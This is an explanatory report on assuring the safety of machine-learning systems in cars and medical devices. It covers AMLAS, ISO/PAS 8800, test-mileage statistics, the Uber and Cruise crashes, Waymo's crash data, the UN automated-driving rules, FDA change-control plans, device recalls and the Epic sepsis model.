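Real fog has no single haze level, because it hides distant things more than near ones. If half the contrast of a sign survives at 80 metres, about 71 percent survives at 40 metres. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5 percent of contrast remains, it is about 350 metres in this fog, and about 175 metres in fog that halves the contrast by 40 metres. Hawkins's list of conditions grades fog only as "none", "low", "med" or "high", so it is unclear which of these a haze level of 0.5 covers. If "high" fog is thicker than a haze level of 0.5, the network has failed its robustness requirement.

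Hawkins suggests that such a finding could change the requirements, so that the car operates only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable way to measure fog. Hawkins also wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example includes no measurements of drivers.

### The method behind the argument

The argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages: define the component's role and safety requirements, translate these into machine-learning requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the system. At each stage, developers fill in a standard pattern of claims with their own evidence and return to an earlier stage if a requirement fails. Hawkins's example stops after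 verification, so it contains no evidence from a car.

AMLAS requires developers to write down every step, which lets an outsider find the gaps in the stop-sign argument. It does not specify what the numbers should be. It also assumes the component's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which presents a safety case for a pedestrian-braking component, describes both AMLAS and ISO 21448 as high-level guidance whose details developers must work out for each case.

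The original method is for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a program has no fixed dataset to inspect, because its own actions affect what it experiences. Developers instead write plans for training and internal testing, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The four data properties now apply to the simulator. Accuracy, for example, means that the simulator reproduces how the real vehicle moves.

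Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle.

| | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 trials) | General verification (500 trials) | Starting near an obstacle (250 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

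The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near an obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The passing results are also doubtful. A success rate measured over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a result of 60.2 percent does not establish that the true rate is at least 60 percent. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones is meant to apply to each mission, but the test result is an average. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 even though half the missions broke the limit.

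### A battery estimator with a simple guard

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. The network calculates the charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature.

The researchers pair the network with an ordinary program that monitors voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. Developers can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and build the monitor, which is simple, to a high ASIL under ISO 26262. But the monitor has to catch every kind of dangerous failure, or safety will still depend partly on the network.

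The researchers then simulated sensor faults by fixing single bits of the input data at 0 or 1. The network's inputs are 64-bit numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. If it sticks at 0, a reading of 0.75 becomes 0.1875, which is still within the range. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimated charge. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings most, yet these faults affected the estimate least, so engineers could not have ranked the dangers from the inputs alone.

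This is useful evidence about the network, but the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, which the researchers left for future tests. They also used data only from discharging batteries, although overcharging happens during charging. They expect the results to carry over to charging.

Still, the battery is an easier case than the stop sign because it has physical limits that a simple program can check without knowing the charge. A car could compare the detector's output with a map of known stop signs, but the map would not include a sign put up yesterday.

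### What developers still have to decide

ISO says in the standard's introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers therefore decide how many missed signs are tolerable, which score to use, how many pictures are enough and when synthetic pictures count as evidence. Two companies could follow the standard and reach very different answers, and an assessor would have to judge each argument on its merits.

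ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this assumption is wrong for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and hand control back to the driver when necessary. Whole-vehicle approval and UL 4600, a standard for vehicle safety cases, raise further questions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models in cars.

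Numbers chosen by judgement may not even be consistent with each other. Abbaspour and colleagues derive sample requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its ODD. The software must be right at least 99 percent of the time and make no more than one error in ten hours. If it reports five times a second, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours. The first requirement allows 1,800 errors in that time, and the second allows one. The researchers offer the list only as a proof of concept, but a developer who copied it would have to notice that the two limits differ.

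ISO is already replacing ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision in February 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a planned report of worked examples, begun in June. In October, ISO registered the first two parts of a full international standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for machine learning.

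## Driverless cars: test miles, safety cases and monitoring after release

Developers can test a whole driverless car by driving it a long way and counting the crashes. This works for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to measure the death rate before releasing the car.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To rule out a given value of p with 95 percent confidence, testers need a run so long that a car with that p would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing it without a fatal crash:

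e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln(20) ≈ 3

This gives the rule of three: after n independent trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to American roads. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show that a driverless car does no worse, a developer needs 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

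Stronger claims need far more driving, as do precise ones. All the figures below are for 95 percent confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
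| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes a car that really is 20 percent better and a test with an 80 percent chance of showing it. The standard set by human drivers also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

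Aircraft software has a much stricter target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. On average, it would take about 1.1 million years to see a failure when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because no feasible experiment can confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

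At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours. A large fleet can eventually drive enough to test a claimed rate of that size, but only after release. To show a rate below one per billion hours, the same fleet would need to drive 3 billion hours, or 75 billion miles.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, using ten releases for 27.5 million miles each. By themselves, the current release's miles show only that its death rate is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

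To count the other 247.5 million miles as evidence, the developer has to argue that the new release is at least as safe as the old ones. This is often reasonable, since a change to how the car parks, for example, should not affect how it detects pedestrians on a main road. The argument is harder to make when developers have retrained a network, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation. In either case, it depends on engineering analysis and tests of the new release, and the old miles count only as far as that analysis is right.

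Developers who have fixed the cause of a failure may also want to discount that failure but keep counting the miles driven without a failure. Butler and Finelli examined statistical models that similarly estimate a corrected program's reliability from how earlier failures became rarer. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

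### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

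| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
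| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but whenever the software changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Successive positions of 6, 5 and 4 metres to the left of the car's path show that an object is crossing, but the last position alone does not show that it is moving. The software also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, which it never did here.

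When the software finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake violently, and they relied on the operator to step in. The software could brake at up to 0.71 g, but only if this would prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

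At 44 miles per hour, the car could have stopped in roughly 40 metres within the software's own braking limits, and it covered that distance in about two seconds. Radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after that would have let the car stop in time.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the fatal crash. The operator was streaming a video and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore knew of the hazard, and a hazard assessment should have covered how the software would handle it and what would happen if the operator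 was not watching. Uber already had cameras facing its operators, and the footage could have shown what happened when they looked away before the crash.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later changed the radar frequency so that both systems could run together. The company also made the software keep an object's history after reclassification and phased out the one-second delay.

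### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its software had predicted crossing paths for the pedestrian and the other car, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. It then lost track of the pedestrian. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane would have avoided contact, but the software sent the braking command half a second later.

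Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. The software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against the trapped pedestrian, and it might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, when it was already moving.

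Engineers call a safe stop of this kind a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but here it was dangerous to move. Koopman argues that the taxi should have stayed still until remote staff allowed it to move, since its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them. Anyone assessing the pull-over manoeuvre should have asked when it could cause harm. Cruise's recall covered 950 units with software produced over two years. The updated software would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash.

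In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman also argues that Cruise could have kept safety drivers in the cars while it developed the technology. The Tempe crash shows that safety drivers help only if the company makes sure they pay attention.

Investigators did not find a broken sensor or computer in either case. The systems behaved as engineers had designed them to, so these crashes are examples of the hazards that ISO 21448 covers. The Cruise crash also exposed a weakness in monitoring after release. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), the footage that Cruise first shared with California's motor vehicle regulator and the press showed the taxi stopping on contact. The regulator disclosed the dragging several weeks later.

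### The driverless record by mid-2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published much more data. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

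| Type of crash | Waymo cars | Human drivers (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that NHTSA requires, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records for similar roads, excluding freeways, and Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about a third of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

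The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on only about three crashes. If the estimate for human drivers is exact, the uncertainty from chance alone still gives a range of roughly 85 to 99 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. The count may also be too low, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the estimated reduction to 90 percent.

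Waymo produces this comparison itself. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provided an outside check in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The institute has some connection to Waymo, whose website quotes the institute's chief research officer in a section on research partners.

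*Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) presents Austin as an exception to the institute's overall result, but Waymo reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. The studies may count different kinds of crash. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

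These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets they use. They do not establish whether the cars have also had fewer fatal crashes, even though Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and RAND's benchmark includes freeways and country roads. The software also changed over the several years it took to drive those miles. Quartz reported a total of over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a single release would have to stay in use for about 16 months to reach 275 million.

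Some faults appeared only after the cars were in service. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars had hit gates and chains, and again after cars had driven past stopped school buses. Crash statistics could not have revealed the school bus fault, because they don't count cars that pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone.

### An argument instead of a pass mark

Since developers cannot prove a car safe by driving it before release, standards bodies have turned to safety cases. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires one for the whole vehicle. It lists hazards and other topics the developer has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark or prescribe a design.

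Developers following UL 4600 should also track safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is wrong. Uber's tests relied on the claim that an operator would watch the road and take over in an emergency. The share of time operators looked away would have been a suitable indicator, and a figure of 34 percent would have shown that the claim was false.

The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for cars that do all the driving themselves in stated conditions. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the two sets suit different legal systems. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for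 countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it has no force until a country writes it into its own law.

Both require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers have to provide four main kinds of evidence:

- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks over the life of the product, which auditors check.
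- A safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulations have to meet criteria for credibility.
- Monitoring after release, with prompt reports of critical events and yearly data on safety performance.

According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. An audit of the management system could have helped at Uber, which the NTSB found had no corporate safety plan and no staff with a background in safety management. The rules are also based on the assumption that the software does not keep learning in the car, so a manufacturer has to release any change in driving behaviour as an update.

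Regulation 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

### Who checks the argument

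The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, list confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of safety cases, and note that companies sometimes write them to document decisions already made. The methods for laying out an argument also offer little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Even an industry with long experience can produce a worthless safety case, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

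A developer can also dismiss a hazard that matters. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" to describe tracking the pedestrian in the San Francisco crash. Before the crash, an assessor might well have accepted that judgement, and would have had no pass mark to check it against. The rules also leave the number of tests open. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on testing how a car falls back to a safe state. The proposal dropped references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and encouraged manufacturers to justify their own number of scenarios. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient assessor in one country could let an unsafe car onto roads in all the others.

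Fixed tests would not remove the problem, because somebody has to choose them, and developers can tune a car to pass tests they know in advance. Few people in 2022 would have written a test with a pedestrian trapped under the car. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, recommend a method that requires developers to record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the claim that pulling over after a crash reduces risk, an obvious defeater is that someone may be under the car. The assessor then has something definite to check, but somebody still has to think of the defeater.

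Assessors can also run their own tests. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs lets them choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. If the car is in a collision during road testing or the assessor's tests, the manufacturer must analyse the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show that it has dealt with the cause before the car can be approved.

Monitoring after release is a further check, but how much it can detect depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles in three months, and at its past rate it would have about one serious crash in six months. If a new release were no safer than human drivers, it would cause about ten in three months, which everyone would notice, but a release that doubled Waymo's past rate would cause only about one, which could easily happen by chance at the old rate. A company whose cars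 drive a million miles in three months would expect only one serious crash in more than a year, even if they were as dangerous as human drivers.

Regulators therefore need data on events that are more common than serious crashes. The UN rules help by requiring reports of emergency manoeuvres and of driving outside the conditions the system was designed for, but someone still has to decide how many such events are too many. The working group that drafted the rules lists monitoring and the requirements for safety cases among the things to improve. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA likewise calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

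Remote assistance is also on the list of topics that the first version does not address. Cruise's taxi needed a person who could remotely stop it from moving off. The group also plans more work on software updates, a problem that medical regulators have tackled by approving some changes in advance.

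## Medical devices that change after clearance

Once hospitals use a program that reads scans, the manufacturer can often collect many more scans than it had during development, and retraining the model on them may improve it. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ordinarily authorises one fixed version. If a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally has to send the FDA a new marketing submission first. Retraining can change a model's output for any patient, so a company that retrained every three months might need four submissions a year. Without them, doctors would keep using a model that the company already knew how to improve.

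In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a device and planned changes to it at the same time. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency had proposed in 2019. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

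Manufacturers can use a plan with any of the three main routes to market. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, while the De Novo route is for new kinds of lower-risk device. Nearly all AI devices take the third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require prospective testing on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many AI devices therefore reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation.

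### What a plan contains

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a different make of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already covers. The device must keep its intended use. Changes to its indications for use (the conditions and patients it is meant for) seldom qualify because the FDA finds it hard to judge their safety in advance.

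The FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves in service. The FAA calls these "learning" systems and has left them for later research. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on such updates. A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify them.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four activities:

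- **Data:** how the company will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a shift in the data over time.
- **Testing:** which measures the company will use, and what results a new version must achieve. If a version fails because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and not release it.
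- **Release:** how the company will install the update, tell users about it, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest version. Suppose a plan lets an update lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, in return for fewer false alarms. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each pass the test and together lower sensitivity from 92 to 82 percent. Comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to 2 points. Similarly, a competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must by law compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one changed under the plan.

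Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If a company tests 20 such versions, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Using the same test data repeatedly lets developers learn what the data contain, so the FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

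In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the tests will control those risks. It must also consider the changes together, because two that are harmless separately may cause harm in combination.

### Adding a new scanner

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans, so that radiologists can read urgent cases first. The FDA cleared it for scanners from makers A and B, on which it finds 92 percent of bleeds. Some hospitals now want to use it with scanners from maker C, whose images look slightly different. The company expected this, and its authorised plan includes adding other makes of scanner.

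The company collects scans from maker C's machines, retrains the model on some of them, and tests it on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. Under the plan, sensitivity on the new scanner can be at most 5 points below the original 92 percent, so the whole 95 percent confidence interval must lie above 87 percent.

If the program finds 276 of 300 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 92 percent, with an interval from about 89 to 95 percent, and it passes. If it finds 46 of 50, its measured sensitivity is the same, but the interval starts at about 84 percent, so it fails. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, since a program that flagged every scan would find every bleed. It also has to retest the program on scanners A and B, because retraining for C may have made the model worse on them.

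| What happens | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| The new version passes every test in the plan | Document the change, update the labelling and release it |
| The new version misses too many bleeds on maker C's scanners | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| After a failure, the company lowers the limit to 80 percent and wants to release | Probably make a new submission, because it did not follow the plan |
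| The company wants the program to read MRI scans too | Make a new submission, because the plan covers only CT |
| The company wants to advertise that the program also finds skull fractures | Make a new submission, because this is a new indication |

The last row resembles an example in the FDA guidance, about software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A version that achieves this needs no new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, even if it is a valuable improvement, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

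Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer decides whether its own results satisfy it. The FDA does not intend to review changes made under the plan again when the company submits later applications. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the agency can seize the device, but someone has to discover the departure first. Some people in aviation want a similar arrangement, but a regulator would probably want to see the test results before each release of a Level A system.

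A plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital changes its scan settings or starts treating different patients, a model can get worse even though no one has modified it, which engineers call performance drift.

### The unfinished guidance on monitoring

Drift can be hard to see in ordinary use, because nobody checks most of the answers. Suppose a hospital uses the bleeding detector on 1,000 CT scans a month, of which 30 show a bleed. At 92 percent sensitivity, the program misses an average of 2.4 bleeds a month. If sensitivity falls to 82 percent, it misses an average of 5.4. But even without drift, it would miss five or more in about 9 percent of months. The hospital would need several months of data to detect the drop, and somebody would have to find the missed bleeds.

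In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether they can restore an earlier version. It also asks how they will track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events. For example, if a program misses a bleed and the radiologist finds the bleed an hour later, the error may not prompt a report.

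A broader guidance document on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and took comments until that April. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency put the final version on its B-list, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

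The draft describes what manufacturers should tell the FDA when they apply. This includes where the data came from, how performance varies between groups of patients, how clinicians will work with the model, and how the company will monitor and manage performance in use, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* (2026). *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA expects this monitoring to identify drift. But even final FDA guidance generally consists of recommendations, whereas the new UN regulation for driverless cars requires manufacturers to report on safety after release.

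The international principles are more general still. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles of good machine learning practice, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in 2025. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, and test devices in clinically relevant conditions. They should assess how well clinicians perform with the model's help as well as how well the model performs alone. The tenth principle is to monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. These are sensible aims, but none has a numerical target, so a company could follow all ten and still test its device on too few patients.

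Meanwhile, change control plans are spreading. RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how other regulators can introduce them.

### What recalls reveal

Two studies have used FDA recalls to examine whether AI devices with weaker clinical evidence have more problems after clearance. Lee and colleagues found a link, but Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found a much weaker one.

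| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Effect of missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Recall rate 1.39 times as high (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

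The 60 devices in the first study had 182 recall events between them, because one device can have several recalls. The share of events in the first year exaggerates how early problems appear, since a device cleared 12 months ago cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. Lee and colleagues accounted for this when they estimated how long devices go without a first recall. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in the first year, compared with an average of about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that. So recalls are more common soon after clearance, when hospitals are finding problems that the original tests missed.

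The evidence on clinical validation is less clear. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information on clinical studies was associated with a higher chance of recall, but their data are consistent with anything from a 16 percent lower recall rate to one three and a half times as high, including no difference. They had only 43 recalled devices, too few to measure the effect precisely. The two studies also define missing evidence differently, and a company may have done a clinical study without describing it in a public summary.

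Lee and colleagues found a stronger association with the type of company. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events, and the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can discover a fault. The study did not adjust for sales, so both explanations remain possible.

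Neither study measures how often the trained model caused the problem. Lee and colleagues put 109 of the 182 events in a category called diagnostic or measurement errors, but such an error can come from a sensor, a chemical or the software that displays an image. Many AI devices are large machines in which the model is a small part. Manufacturers have recalled such devices for weak batteries, a probe handle that could crack, and grease that left marks on head scans. Software faults have included flipped images and scans from the wrong patient. These are ordinary engineering mistakes, and better machine-learning guidelines would not prevent them.

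Recalls also miss many problems with models. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and a manufacturer may correct a poor model in such an update. More importantly, a company won't recall a device for a fault that nobody has noticed, so a low recall rate may mean either that a model works well or that no one has compared its answers with what happened to the patients.

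### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers at the University of Michigan made that comparison for a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, had built the model into its product to warn staff about patients at risk. The FDA had not reviewed the model, so it would not have appeared in the recall studies.

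Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, applied it to 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, they got these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

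The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7 percent of all patients, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model identified, and those 183 were the patients an alert could have helped most.

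A hospital can change the threshold, so Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests one reason for the difference. The model's AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model may have been picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. A developer who tests such a model on complete records can get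 a high AUC from predictions that come too late to be useful.

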